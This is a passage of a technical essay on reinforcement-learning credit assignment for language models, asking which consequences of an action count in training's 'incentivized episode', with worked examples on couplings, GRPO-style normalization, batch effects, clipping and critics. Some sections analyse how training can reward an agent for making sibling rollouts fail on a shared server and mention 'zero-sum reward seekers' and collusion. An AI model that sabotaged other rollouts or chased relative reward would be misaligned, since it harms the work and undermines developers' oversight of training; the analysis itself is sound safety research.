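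If the agent's action affects both checks, averaging over the reviewer's decisions is not enough. For example, careful work might satisfy both the tests and the reviewer, while careless work satisfies neither. We should then change both consequences together to what careless work would have produced. The weight falls from 1 to 0, and training responds to this difference. The Halpern–Pearl definitions are better suited to explaining where a particular reward came from than to measuring how much a model could gain.

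### When the reward is random

Many rewards involve chance. An AI judge that samples its answer can give the same program different scores, and human raters disagree. Suppose the reward is 1 with probability 0.6 if C holds and with probability 0.4 if it doesn't, and the weight equals the reward. These probabilities don't determine whether the weight in a given rollout would have been different without C.

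We could rerun the grading with C absent and compare the results. Over many rollouts, the actual and rerun rewards would differ in

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent

of cases. But if we rerun the grading with C still in place, the rewards differ in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 percent of cases. Most of the disagreement comes from drawing again. If any difference between runs were enough to pass the test, even an event with no bearing on the reward would often seem to be within-episode.

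To remove this noise, we can use the same random number in both cases. Let u be a random number between 0 and 1. If C holds, the reward is 1 when u is below 0.6, and if C doesn't hold, the reward is 1 when u is below 0.4. The two rewards then differ only when u falls between 0.4 and 0.6, which happens 20 percent of the time. If C is the same in both cases, the rewards never differ. This corresponds to keeping the background factors fixed in the example with X, Y and Z.

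Using the shared number requires an assumption about how u determines the reward without C. Suppose the reward without C is instead 1 when u is 0.6 or more. A reward of 1 still has probability 0.4, but the rewards with and without C now always differ. An assumption about how the random draws in the actual and altered cases are related is called a coupling.

We can describe every coupling in this example with one number. Let q be the probability that the reward would be 1 both with C and without it. The probability that C gains a reward is then 0.6 − q, and the probability that C loses one is 0.4 − q. Together:

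probability that the rewards differ = (0.6 − q) + (0.4 − q) = 1 − 2q

average gain from C = (0.6 − q) − (0.4 − q) = 0.2

Since q can be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, the probability that the rewards differ can be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent. The average gain doesn't depend on q.

| Coupling | q | Rewards differ | A reward earned with C would have been lost without it | Average gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
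| Shared random number | 0.40 | 20% | 33% | 0.2 |
| Independent draws | 0.24 | 52% | 60% | 0.2 |
| Opposite draws | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.2 |

We can't determine which row is right by collecting more data. A developer can estimate the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 precisely by running a million rollouts with C and a million without it. But each rollout shows the reward in only one of the two cases, so the data can't determine q. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, discuss this problem for medical treatment. Suppose a patient receives a drug and survives, and we want to know whether the patient would have survived without it. Different causal models can imply the same survival rates with and without the drug but give different answers about that patient.

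If rewards are 0 or 1, assuming monotonicity can settle the question. Here, monotonicity means that C never changes a rollout's reward from 1 to 0. Then 0.4 − q must be 0, which gives the same 20 percent as the shared random number. Oberst and Sontag call monotonicity plausible but untestable. It might be reasonable if C is a passed test, but less so if C is a joke in a program's comments, which could please one reviewer and annoy another.

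With more than two outcomes, even a shared random number can give conflicting answers about what the alternative would have led to. In one of Oberst and Sontag's examples, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the actual action, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under an alternative. For each action, we can draw an outcome by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into segments of those lengths and seeing where u lands. The order of the segments has no effect on how often each outcome occurs, but it can change the answer. Suppose u lands in the actual action's segment for outcome 2. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the alternative would have led to outcome 3, but if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have led to outcome 4.

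The switch to outcome 3 is strange because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that rules it out. An outcome may change from i to j only if the alternative action multiplies the probability of j by more than it multiplies the probability of i. Here those factors are 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so outcome 2 can stay the same or become outcome 4. Oberst and Sontag also provide a mechanism that satisfies the condition, which adds a separate random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and picks the outcome with the largest total. To find the counterfactual outcome, we keep the added numbers and change only the probabilities. This is a sensible way to choose a coupling, but Oberst and Sontag acknowledge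 that we cannot use data to distinguish it from other mechanisms with the same probabilities.

The developer of an AI judge can look up how it draws random numbers, but this settles the coupling only for that program. Another program can sample from the same probabilities by a different mechanism, such as Gumbel numbers instead of segments, and the model would learn the same thing from either on average. Reusing a random seed is also fragile. If the altered case makes the judge write one extra word, every later draw may come from a different place in the random sequence, and the result is close to an independent draw.

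Single-case counterfactuals can still help developers decide what to inspect. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and used a model that omitted glucose and diabetes to evaluate a learned treatment policy. The policy looked better than the physicians' but was worse. In about 10 percent of the cases, the model implied that a patient who died would probably have lived under the new policy. The counterfactual for one of these cases was wrong, but inspecting the case revealed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

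### Comparing expected weights

The gradient test can avoid couplings by comparing expected weights, as the signed measure S does. In the example, S = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for any q, because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, however the two random draws are related. Each average involves only one case, so a developer can estimate it by setting C and running the grader many times.

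Expected weights also match what a policy gradient responds to. If an action always causes C, the alternative never does, and nothing else differs between them, the average push toward the action is p(1 − p) × 0.2. This push is the same whether C changed the reward in 20 percent of rollouts or in all of them.

We have to average the weight, not the reward. Suppose C replaces a guaranteed reward of 0.5 with a coin flip between 0 and 1. The expected reward is still 0.5, so if the weight equals the reward, S = 0. C adds noise to training but creates no average incentive, even though it changes the weight in every rollout. Now suppose the software caps rewards at 0.8 before using them as weights. The coin flip then gives an average weight of 0.4, so S = −0.1 and training discourages C.

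To compute the expected weight, we should hold fixed the situation in which the model acted and average over chance events that its action didn't determine. If we held every random draw fixed instead, the expected weight would just be the weight in that one rollout, and the problem of couplings would return. In some training runs, what we average over determines whether most of the data seems to carry any incentive.

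### When a developer grades only some rollouts

Suppose a developer scores a random 10 percent of rollouts because grading is expensive. A scored rollout gets a weight of 1 if C holds and 0 if it doesn't. An unscored rollout gets a weight of 0 whether or not C holds.

If we apply the test to each rollout separately, C is irrelevant in 90 percent of them, because the software set the weight to 0 and changing C would not have changed that. C could then be within-episode for one rollout and beyond-episode for another with the same actions and consequences. But the lottery doesn't depend on what the model did, and the model had no information about the result, so its incentive was the same in both rollouts.

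The expected weight is 0.1 if C holds and 0 if it doesn't, so S = 0.1. C counts in every rollout, at a tenth of its full strength. The developer could restore it to full strength by multiplying the scores by ten or by averaging each update over only the scored rollouts. Neither adjustment would change which consequences are within-episode.

This answer changes if the model can tell which rollouts the developer will score. Suppose scored tasks carry a visible label. The model then acts in two situations, and we should average over each separately. S is 1 for labeled tasks and 0 for unlabeled ones, so training gives the model no direct reason to bring about C when the label is missing.

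Whether a rollout enters the lottery may also depend on the consequence. Suppose a user's complaint always triggers a review that gives a weight of −1. Without a complaint, the rollout enters the 10 percent lottery and gets a weight of 1 if the developer scores it. A complaint therefore lowers the expected weight from 0.1 to −1. We would miss most of this effect if we held fixed that nobody scored the rollout, because the complaint changes whether someone scores it.

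### How credit-assignment methods use counterfactuals

Some reinforcement learning algorithms build counterfactuals into the credit weight to reduce noise, separating what an action achieved from what would have happened anyway. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ask what the return would have been if the agent had acted differently while outside factors stayed the same.

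In their example, Alice joins a soccer game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. The reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and with no prior knowledge of the teams, the baseline is 0. Every action Alice took therefore gets a weight of +1, including her mistakes. Mesnard and colleagues instead let the baseline use information that became available later, such as Megan's skill. If a team with a player like Megan averages a reward of 0.9, the weight on each of Alice's actions falls to 0.1.

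This affects the single-case test. Suppose Megan had been a weak player, the team had lost, and the expected result with such a teammate was −0.9. With the ordinary baseline, Alice's weight would change from +1 to −1. With the hindsight baseline, it would change only from 0.1 to −0.1, so Megan's skill would have little effect on the weight, even though the game is the same.

Mesnard and colleagues prove that a baseline can use any hindsight information without changing the average update, as long as that information is independent of the agent's action in the given situation. The baseline's contribution then averages to zero, as it does with an ordinary baseline. If Megan played well partly because Alice passed well, Megan's play is not independent of Alice's action, and a baseline that included it would subtract some of the credit Alice had earned. The method would then need to correct for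 how much Megan's play reveals about Alice's action.

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, introduce a method called Counterfactual Contribution Analysis, or COCOA. The question in their title sounds like one about a single case, but COCOA answers it with probabilities. For an action a in situation s and a later reward r, it computes a contribution coefficient:

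κ(s, a, r) = P(reach r | s, a) / P(reach r | s) − 1

Suppose a reward follows one action 60 percent of the time and another action 40 percent of the time, and the model picks each action half the time. The reward then follows 50 percent of the time overall, so the coefficients are 0.6/0.5 − 1 = +0.2 and 0.4/0.5 − 1 = −0.2. This calculation uses no coupling. COCOA can also calculate the ratio backwards from the reward. The first action appears in 60 percent of rollouts with the reward and 50 percent of all rollouts, so its ratio is again 0.6/0.5 = 1.2.

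COCOA computes a coefficient for every available action, so one reward can change the probabilities of actions that the model did not take. The phrase "the gradient applied to that action" therefore covers only part of the update, and the gradient test has to include how a consequence changes the gradient for each action.

Meulemans and colleagues also show why the description of the outcome matters. An earlier method measured how much an action contributed to reaching a particular state rather than a particular reward. States contain many details, and almost any action changes one of them. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, then every action in a rollout was necessary for reaching the exact state that followed, and the method reduces to REINFORCE. The same problem can arise in the gradient test if C is "the exact contents of the disk at minute 30". Almost every action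 then affects C, including edits to comments that the grader never reads.

COCOA applies its coefficients only to later rewards and treats the immediate reward as REINFORCE does. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can reintroduce noise. It uses a 50-step task in which only the first action matters. Every step before the last gives a random reward of −0.08 or +0.12, whatever the agent does. The last step gives +0.02 if the first action was right and −0.02 if it was wrong. For the first action, COCOA removes the noise from later steps but keeps the noise from the first step, which is five times as large as the difference the action makes.

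Their method, R-HCA, also applies the coefficients to immediate rewards. A random reward is equally likely after either action, so it contributes equally to both and cancels within a single update. When the probabilities are known exactly, the first-step noise has no effect on the gradient, even in a single rollout. R-HCA learned the umbrella task much faster than COCOA when both used the exact probabilities. In a separate test with one decision and two actions, the gradient variance was 0.11 for R-HCA and 5.99 for COCOA. COCOA can still have lower variance in some tasks, such as those where immediate and later rewards tend to offset each other.

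These methods are a reason to use expected weights in the gradient test. When their assumptions hold, replacing REINFORCE with them keeps the average direction of training the same but changes which chance events affect the gradient in a single rollout. A single-case test would therefore give the incentivized episode different contents before and after the switch, even though the average incentive was the same.

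In practice, an algorithm has to estimate the probability that an action preceded a reward, and errors in that estimate can bias the update. Ramesh and colleagues point out that the true probability depends on the policy. As the model changes how often it takes each action, old data becomes a poor guide to which actions lead to which rewards, so developers usually train these estimates only on the latest rollouts.

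## When an action's gradient depends on the rest of the batch

In most of the examples so far, an action's weight depends on rewards from its own rollout. Many methods for training language models also use rewards from other rollouts. Under GRPO, which compares G rollouts of the same prompt, every action in rollout i gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used 64 rollouts per question.

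Suppose a coding agent attempts a task four times and earns rewards of (1, 1, 0, 0). The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the first rollout's weight is (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1.00. If the second rollout had failed, the rewards would be (1, 0, 0, 0), with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, and the first rollout's weight would be 1.73. The gradient for each action in the first rollout would be 73 percent larger, even though the rollout itself is the same.

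### How much a sibling matters under different methods

The size of this effect depends on the normalization. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, propose Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by σ. They argue that the division gives too much weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts in the group. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) includes a variant that divides by the group mean instead of σ. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, normalize over the whole batch, which typically holds a thousand or more rollouts on many prompts. A second version subtracts the group mean before normalizing over the batch.

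For the first rollout in the coding example, these methods give the following weights:

| Method | Rewards (1, 1, 0, 0) | Rewards (1, 0, 0, 0) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.00 | 1.73 | +0.73 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| RLOO | 0.67 | 1.00 | +0.33 |
| Division by the group mean | 1.00 | 3.00 | +2.00 |
| REINFORCE++, batch of 1,000, half passing | 1.000 | 1.002 | +0.002 |

The GRPO weights also depend on the formula for the standard deviation. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1 instead of n, which would make the two weights 0.87 and 1.50.

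Developers were still using several of these forms in 2026. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) compares ten GRPO-style methods. Six divide by the group's standard deviation, but Dr. GRPO and the version behind DeepSeek-V3.2 do not. *OpenSearch-VL* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, describes the standard form. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) drops the division, after finding that this raised scores by 0.06 on average. Hu and colleagues cite ScaleRL, a 16,000-GPU-hour study that found batch-wide normalization slightly better than GRPO's. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, the choice made little difference to a billion-parameter model's accuracy after 80 training steps. But the table shows that the choice can change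 a sibling's effect on the weight a thousandfold.

### Separate and shared sandboxes

If each rollout runs in its own sandbox, an isolated copy of the task environment, nothing the agent does in the first rollout can make the second one fail. That failure changes the action's gradient, but the action didn't cause it, so it falls outside the episode.

It also creates no incentive under Dr. GRPO. In a group of four, the weight after passing minus the weight after failing is always 0.75, whatever the siblings do. Under GRPO, this difference depends slightly on the siblings' results. If one of the three siblings passes, the first rollout gets 1.00 for passing and −0.58 for failing, a difference of 1.58. If none of them passes, it gets 1.73 for passing and 0 for failing, a difference of 1.73. The siblings therefore change how strongly training favors passing, but not whether it does. *GRPO, Dr.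 GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes the large-group version of this result, in which GRPO with pass/fail rewards raises 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the pass rate p. Since 2·arcsin(√p) increases with p, training still favors passing.

Now suppose the four rollouts share a test server, and one agent uses it so heavily that a sibling's tests time out. The sibling's failure is a consequence of the agent's action and raises the weight on that action from 1.00 to 1.73. The signed measure S is +0.73, so training favors the sibling's failure, even though nobody designed a reward for it.

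Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* briefly mentions that such training might produce zero-sum reward seekers, which are models that want their reward to be high relative to the rewards of other rollouts on the same or similar inputs. The post suggests that these models might be less likely to collude with one another, but it gives no experimental evidence.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, calculate how much a sibling's reward counts on average. They study rewards that depend on the whole group, such as a bonus for answers that differ from the siblings' answers. For RLOO, and for GRPO without the division by σ, they prove that the average update follows

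own expected reward + α × siblings' total expected reward, with α = −1/(G − 1)

The proof assumes that the software draws the responses independently. The same algebra should apply to a shared server if its effects appear only in the rewards. Suppose heavy use of the server lowers the agent's own expected reward by 0.1 and each of three siblings' by 0.5. With G = 4, each sibling's reward has weight α = −1/3, so the total is −0.1 + 1.5/3 = +0.4. Training therefore favors heavy use, even though it lowers the expected reward of everyone in the group. A larger group doesn't necessarily help. The weight on each sibling's loss shrinks as G grows, but if heavy use lowers every sibling's expected reward by 0.5, their combined loss grows by the same factor and the total is still +0.4.

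In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this effect changed what models learned. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country would, with a reward for matching the spread of real answers. After GRPO training with two responses per question, at least 90 percent of the model's answers were the same on 97 percent of the test items, and its squared error had risen from 0.20 to 0.49. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, sets α to +1 and reduced the error to 0.08 with the same reward. A yes-or-no test of whether a sibling's reward affects the gradient would give the same result for both methods, even though GRPO discourages the model from raising that reward and Team-GRPO encourages it to.

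The sign also matters when one rollout can influence the next. Suppose a developer trains a chess program on four games in a row, treats them as one group and lets the program keep notes between games. In game 1, it writes a note that turns a loss in game 2 into a win. If the software subtracts the group mean, the win lowers the weight on writing the note by 0.25, which discourages the program from preparing for later games. The yes-or-no test still puts game 2 within the episode for that action, which wrongly suggests that training encourages such preparation.

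Some rewards have no effect on the weight. In an example from Gao and colleagues, two equally good answers earn 0.8 each if they are identical and 2.4 each if they are as different as possible. With a group of two, GRPO gives both answers a weight of 0 in either case. A developer who checked only whether the difference between the answers changed their rewards would wrongly conclude that training encouraged different answers.

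### Small changes and large ones

For small changes to a sibling's reward, we can calculate the effect by taking a derivative. Increasing rⱼ affects Aᵢ by raising the mean and by changing the standard deviation:

∂μ/∂rⱼ = 1/G and ∂σ/∂rⱼ = (rⱼ − μ)/(Gσ) = Aⱼ/G

Putting these into the derivative of (rᵢ − μ)/σ gives, for any sibling j,

∂Aᵢ/∂rⱼ = −1/(Gσ) − AᵢAⱼ/(Gσ) = −(1 + AᵢAⱼ)/(Gσ)

With rewards (1, 0, 0, 0), the first rollout's weight is √3 and each failing sibling's is −1/√3. Their product is −1, so the derivative is zero. A slightly higher reward for a failing sibling raises the mean but brings the rewards closer together, and the two effects cancel. A full change from 0 to 1 nevertheless lowers the first rollout's weight a great deal:

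| Sibling's reward | First rollout's weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

This happens in every group with both passes and failures. Bay and Yearick's formulas for pass/fail rewards give a passing rollout a weight of √((G − k)/k) and a failing one −√(k/(G − k)), where k of the group's G rollouts pass. The product of the two weights is always −1, so a developer who computed derivatives with a program would find that no passing rollout was sensitive to any failing sibling.

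Dividing by σ can also give tiny reward differences a large effect. Suppose all four rollouts pass, but the software subtracts a small penalty f from the last one's reward, so the rewards are (1, 1, 1, 1 − f). The standard deviation is 0.43f, and the last rollout's weight is −0.75f/0.43f = −1.73 for any f above zero. A penalty of 0.001 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 0.1, while no penalty leaves every weight at 0. If C is the size of the penalty, the gradient test puts it outside the episode, but if C is whether there is a penalty, the test puts it inside. Hu and colleagues warn that weights explode when rewards in a group are nearly equal. Under GRPO's formula, no weight can exceed √(G − 1) in magnitude, which is 1.73 here, but a trivial difference in reward can produce a weight of that size.

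*When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) addresses this problem in training a model that is penalized for unnecessary visual checks. Its software normalizes the reward for a correct answer as GRPO does, but only subtracts the mean from the penalty. One extra unnecessary check then changes the weight by exactly its penalty. *MemCalib* (2026) describes another approach, GDPO, which normalizes each type of reward separately before adding them. So the effect of the same penalty can depend on whether the software adds rewards before or after normalizing them.

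Dr. GRPO avoids the problem. Its weight falls by 1/G for each unit increase in a sibling's reward, so a change of 0.1 has a tenth of the effect of a change of 1. As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO's weight a nonlinear function of every reward in the group. For GRPO, we should therefore recompute the whole weight using values that the consequence could have taken. If the grader gives only 0 or 1, we should compare the weights at 0 and 1.

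### When the whole batch matters slightly

With batch-wide normalization, every reward in the batch affects every weight. Suppose half of 1,000 rollouts pass. Changing one failing rollout's reward from 0 to 1 raises the mean by 0.001 and lowers the weight of each rollout that already passed by about 0.002. The same change moves that rollout's own weight by about 2, a thousand times as much.

If the rollouts are isolated, requiring that the action affect the consequence excludes these tiny effects. But rollouts often share resources, such as a search service or a pool of machines, and heavy use by one can occasionally cause an unrelated one to fail. The yes-or-no test then counts that failure as part of the episode, just as it counts the action's own reward, and it could count almost anything else that happens in the batch.

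The batch can also affect an action's gradient without changing its advantage. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, divides the group's total by the number of tokens in all its responses (*Reasoning Curriculum*, 2025). If four responses have 100 tokens each, the divisor is 400. If one response has 700 tokens instead, the divisor is 1,000, and the gradient of every token in the group shrinks by 60 percent. The original GRPO divides each response's contribution by that response's length, so a wrong answer with a weight of −1 gives each token −0.01 if it has 100 tokens but −0.001 if it has 1,000. Liu and colleagues, who developed Dr. GRPO, argue that this encourages long wrong answers. An early decision that makes an answer longer therefore has a consequence within the episode even if the grader ignores length.

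Many developers also cap the size, or norm, of the total gradient to prevent any update from changing the model too much. If the cap is 1 and the total norm is 4, the software multiplies the gradient by 0.25. If an event elsewhere in the batch raises the norm to 5, the multiplier falls to 0.20, and every action's contribution to the update shrinks by a fifth, regardless of what the action was.

### Before or after clipping and the optimizer

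The phrase "the gradient applied to that action" doesn't specify whether to measure the gradient before or after the software rescales it to cap the batch's gradient norm. An unrelated event that raises this norm affects the action's gradient only if we measure it after the rescaling.

The cap can also hide real consequences. If a batch contains only one action, raising its weight from 4 to 5 might raise the total norm from 4 to 5, but the cap would reduce the norm to 1 in both cases. If we measure the gradient after the cap, whatever raised the weight seems to be outside the episode.

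Using the gradient before the cap usually solves both problems, because the cap shrinks every action's gradient by the same factor. It fails when one action dominates the norm. Suppose, again in a batch of one, that a safe choice always gets a weight of 1, while a gamble gets 200 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected weight, 2 against 1. But if a weight of 1 produces a gradient of norm 1, the cap reduces the norm from the gamble's rare success from 200 to 1, and the gamble's average step is 0.01. Training would favor the safe choice, whose step is always 1. In a large batch where no action contributes much to the norm, the factor hardly depends on any one action, so the expected weight before the cap is a good predictor of which choice training favors.

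Some limits apply to each action or rollout separately. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) caps the normalized advantage. With a cap of 1, the first rollout in the coding example has a weight of 1.00 whether or not its sibling fails, so training no longer favors that failure. We should include this kind of limit when we compute the weight, because it changes how much the model can gain from one action relative to another.

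PPO's clipping, which GRPO also uses, can remove the gradient for an action with a positive advantage once earlier steps on the same batch have made that action much more probable. Raising the advantage further then has no effect on the gradient. But if a user's complaint turns the advantage from +1 to −1, the gradient returns, because clipping does not block updates that make the action less probable again. At this step, the episode would therefore include the complaint but not extra praise.

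This answer depends on how many times the software reuses the data. In DeepSeekMath's training, the model received a single update after each round of sampling, so no action's probability had changed when the software computed its gradient, and the clipping never applied. Simulations by Gao and colleagues support measuring the weight before this clipping. Even with up to eight passes over each batch, the trained policies ended within 0.074 of the policies predicted from the unclipped weights. By the same distance measure, the policies predicted for GRPO and Team-GRPO were 0.50 to 1.10 apart.

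After clipping, the software passes the gradient to an optimizer, which sets how far each parameter moves. The commonly used AdamW optimizer keeps a running average of past gradients and divides it by the square root of a running average of their squares. Fontana and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for moving away from a reference model, multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the updates practically unchanged. They also prove that when clipping reduces a gradient to zero, the running average of past gradients can keep moving the model in the same direction.

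Applying the gradient test after the optimizer would therefore make it harder to separate the effects of different actions. If the running average keeps 90 percent of its value at each update, a gradient still contributes about half as much seven updates later. It also affects the running average of squared gradients, which changes the size of later updates for other actions. There is no unique way to divide the resulting parameter change among the actions that contributed to it. The test works better on the weight, before the optimizer combines the gradients.

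### Groups with equal rewards

If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, all their weights are zero and the group contributes nothing. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls prompts that produce such groups "zero-variance prompts". DAPO discards these groups and samples more. They can be common. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on a set of 215,608 math problems, 44 percent of groups of eight rollouts would be all correct or all incorrect.

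A rollout's result can be within-episode even if its group is discarded. Suppose all four rollouts in a group passed, so the software discarded the group and the first rollout's weight was 0. If the first rollout had failed, the rewards would have been (0, 1, 1, 1), the software would have kept the group, and that rollout's weight would have been −1.73. Its result is therefore within-episode, as long as we let the decision to discard the group change too. If we held that decision fixed, every consequence in the discarded groups would seem to be irrelevant.

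We should also include discarded groups when we average. Suppose each rollout in a group of four has a 50% chance of passing. A passing rollout's average weight is 0.81 over all groups, but 0.92 over the groups that the software keeps. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyzes the kept groups and finds that they undervalue correct answers on hard prompts and overvalue them on sufficiently easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias.

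GRPO is insensitive to events that change every reward in a group equally. If an agent crashes a server that all four rollouts need, the rewards go from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 0, 0) and every weight stays at 0, so training doesn't discourage the crash. With batch-wide normalization and half of 1,000 rollouts passing, the same crash would lower the agent's weight from 1 to about −1. The crash would therefore count as within-episode under batch-wide normalization but not under GRPO.

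### A threshold, fixed statistics or a signed measure

One remedy for overcounting is to ignore small effects. We might exclude a consequence if it changes the weight by less than 1 percent as much as a change in the action's own reward would. This would exclude the single unrelated failure in a batch of 1,000, which has about 0.1 percent of that effect.

Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and small effects can add up. Suppose an agent's heavy use of a shared service causes 100 of the other rollouts to fail. The pass rate falls from 50 to 40 percent, and the agent's weight rises from 1.00 to 1.22. Each failure's effect is below the threshold, but together the failures have about 11 percent of the effect of the agent's own reward. A threshold should therefore apply to the combined effect of everything the action changes.

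We could instead treat the batch statistics (μ, σ and any shared scale factor) as constants. Other rollouts' rewards would then never count. This is reasonable for isolated rollouts in a large batch, since Hu and colleagues note that the mean and standard deviation become nearly constant in batches of about a thousand. In a small group, it can be inaccurate even about the action's own reward. With rewards (1, 0, 0, 0), changing the first reward to 0 lowers that rollout's weight by 1.73, but the calculated drop with fixed statistics is 2.31. If all the rewards in a group are equal, σ is zero and the formula is undefined. And if rollouts share an environment, this method misses any incentive to make the others fail.

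| Consequence of the action | Yes-or-no test | 1 percent threshold | Fixed statistics | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sibling fails, GRPO group of four | Within | Within | Beyond | +0.73 |
| One other rollout fails, batch of 1,000 | Within | Beyond | Beyond | +0.002 |
| 100 other rollouts fail, batch of 1,000 | Within | Beyond if judged one by one | Beyond | +0.22 |
| All four rollouts fail instead of passing, GRPO | Beyond | Beyond | No answer | 0 |

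The signed measure S is the most informative of these because it gives both the size and the direction of an effect, but it can take a lot of compute. If rollouts share an environment, a developer may have to run the whole group many times, both with and without the consequence. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) explains that feeding the same text back to a model does not restore the state of its environment, so these comparisons should start from a saved copy of that state. Zhang also recommends repeating nominally identical runs to measure how much their results vary. If a consequence changes the weight by less than the weight varies between those repeats, the developer can't tell its effect from noise.

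## When a critic or rater predicts the outcome before it happens

In most of the examples so far, the software computes an action's weight from events that have already happened, but it can also use a forecast. In a footnote, Carlsmith imagines a model that acts at time t1. At t2, a human predicts how many gold coins the action will lead to at t5. At t3, before the coins arrive, the software applies a gradient that reflects this prediction.

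Suppose the human predicts 8 coins, the weight equals the prediction, and 10 coins arrive. If we change the 10 coins to 0, the weight is still 8, so the coins are outside the episode under the gradient test. If we change the prediction from 8 to 3, the weight falls to 3. The action affects the prediction, so the prediction is within the episode. Training therefore favors actions that the human expects to produce coins, whether or not they do. This assumes that the human's way of predicting stays fixed. If the human learns from outcomes during the run, those outcomes can also affect the model through later predictions.

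### Why Carlsmith excludes predictions

Carlsmith also leaves such coins out of the incentivized episode, because causal sensitivity, as he uses the term, requires the coins to arrive before the update. He calls influence through prediction more "philosophically fraught". With a perfect predictor, the gradients would be the same as those computed after waiting for the coins, as if information had traveled back in time from t5.

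This is more a choice about how to use a term than an argument. He concedes that if the episode extends to t5 when the software waits for the coins, it plausibly should also extend to t5 when a perfect predictor makes waiting unnecessary. Even a good but imperfect predictor makes the gradients sensitive, in some sense, to events that haven't happened yet.

Interventional counterfactuals explain how identical gradients can produce different answers. A perfect predictor is right because she can see what will cause the coins, such as the action and the situation. If we set the coins to 0 at t5 without changing their causes, neither her prediction at t2 nor the weight changes. On a backtracking reading, 0 coins would mean that something earlier had been different, so she would have predicted 0.

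The interventional reading gives a clear but awkward answer. If a developer replaced the perfect predictor with a rule that waits until t5, every update would be the same, and so would the finished model. Yet the episode would end at t5 instead of t2, so we could learn nothing from its length about what training had done to the model.

### A critic's forecast in place of the outcome

Perfect predictors don't exist, but a common family of algorithms raises the same problem with ordinary ones. In temporal-difference learning, the software doesn't wait for the final outcome. It compares the critic's forecasts from before and after the action:

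δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(s) is the critic's forecast for state s, and γ is the discount. Using a forecast in place of future rewards is called bootstrapping.

Consider a coding agent that gets a reward of 10 if the project builds at the end of a long task and 0 if it doesn't. Before a certain edit, the critic's value is 4, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance of success. After the edit, it is 8. The edit earns no immediate reward and there is no discount, so its weight is 0 + 8 − 4 = +4. With the full observed return, the weight would be the final reward minus 4:

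| Credit weight on the edit | Build succeeds | Build fails |
|---|---|---|
| One-step temporal difference | +4 | +4 |
| Full observed return | +6 | −4 |

Under the one-step method, changing the final outcome never changes the weight. By the strict test, the episode therefore lasts one step, even though the method is meant to optimize long-run reward. A chess program trained this way could learn to give up its queen for a win thirty moves later, because the critic's value estimate would rise after the sacrifice.

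If the critic is right, the build succeeds 80 percent of the time after the edit. The full-return weight then averages 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = +4, which equals the one-step weight. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) show more generally, in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, that δₜ is an unbiased estimate of the advantage when the value function is correct. So the two methods give the edit the same average weight and differ only in noise.

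Expected weights don't solve this problem, although they solved a similar one for methods such as COCOA. The signed measure S for changing the outcome from failure to success is +10 with the full return and 0 with the one-step method. The one-step method credits the edit for putting the project in a state that the critic values highly, so changing only the outcome after that state doesn't change the credit.

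The methods can give weights of opposite sign when the critic is wrong. Suppose the edit looks like an improvement but introduces a subtle bug, so the build succeeds only 20 percent of the time. The full-return weight averages 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 4 = −2. If the critic's forecast is still 8, the one-step weight is still +4, and training reinforces an edit that halves the chance of success. Schulman and colleagues consider this kind of bias worse than noise because collecting more data doesn't remove it.

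Of the two forecasts, only V(sₜ₊₁) can cause this bias, because it depends on what the action did and is used to assign the action credit. V(sₜ) is a baseline, so its errors cancel on average. A critic that supplies only baselines therefore doesn't shorten the episode under the strict test, so knowing that a training run uses a critic isn't enough to tell whether its episodes are shorter.

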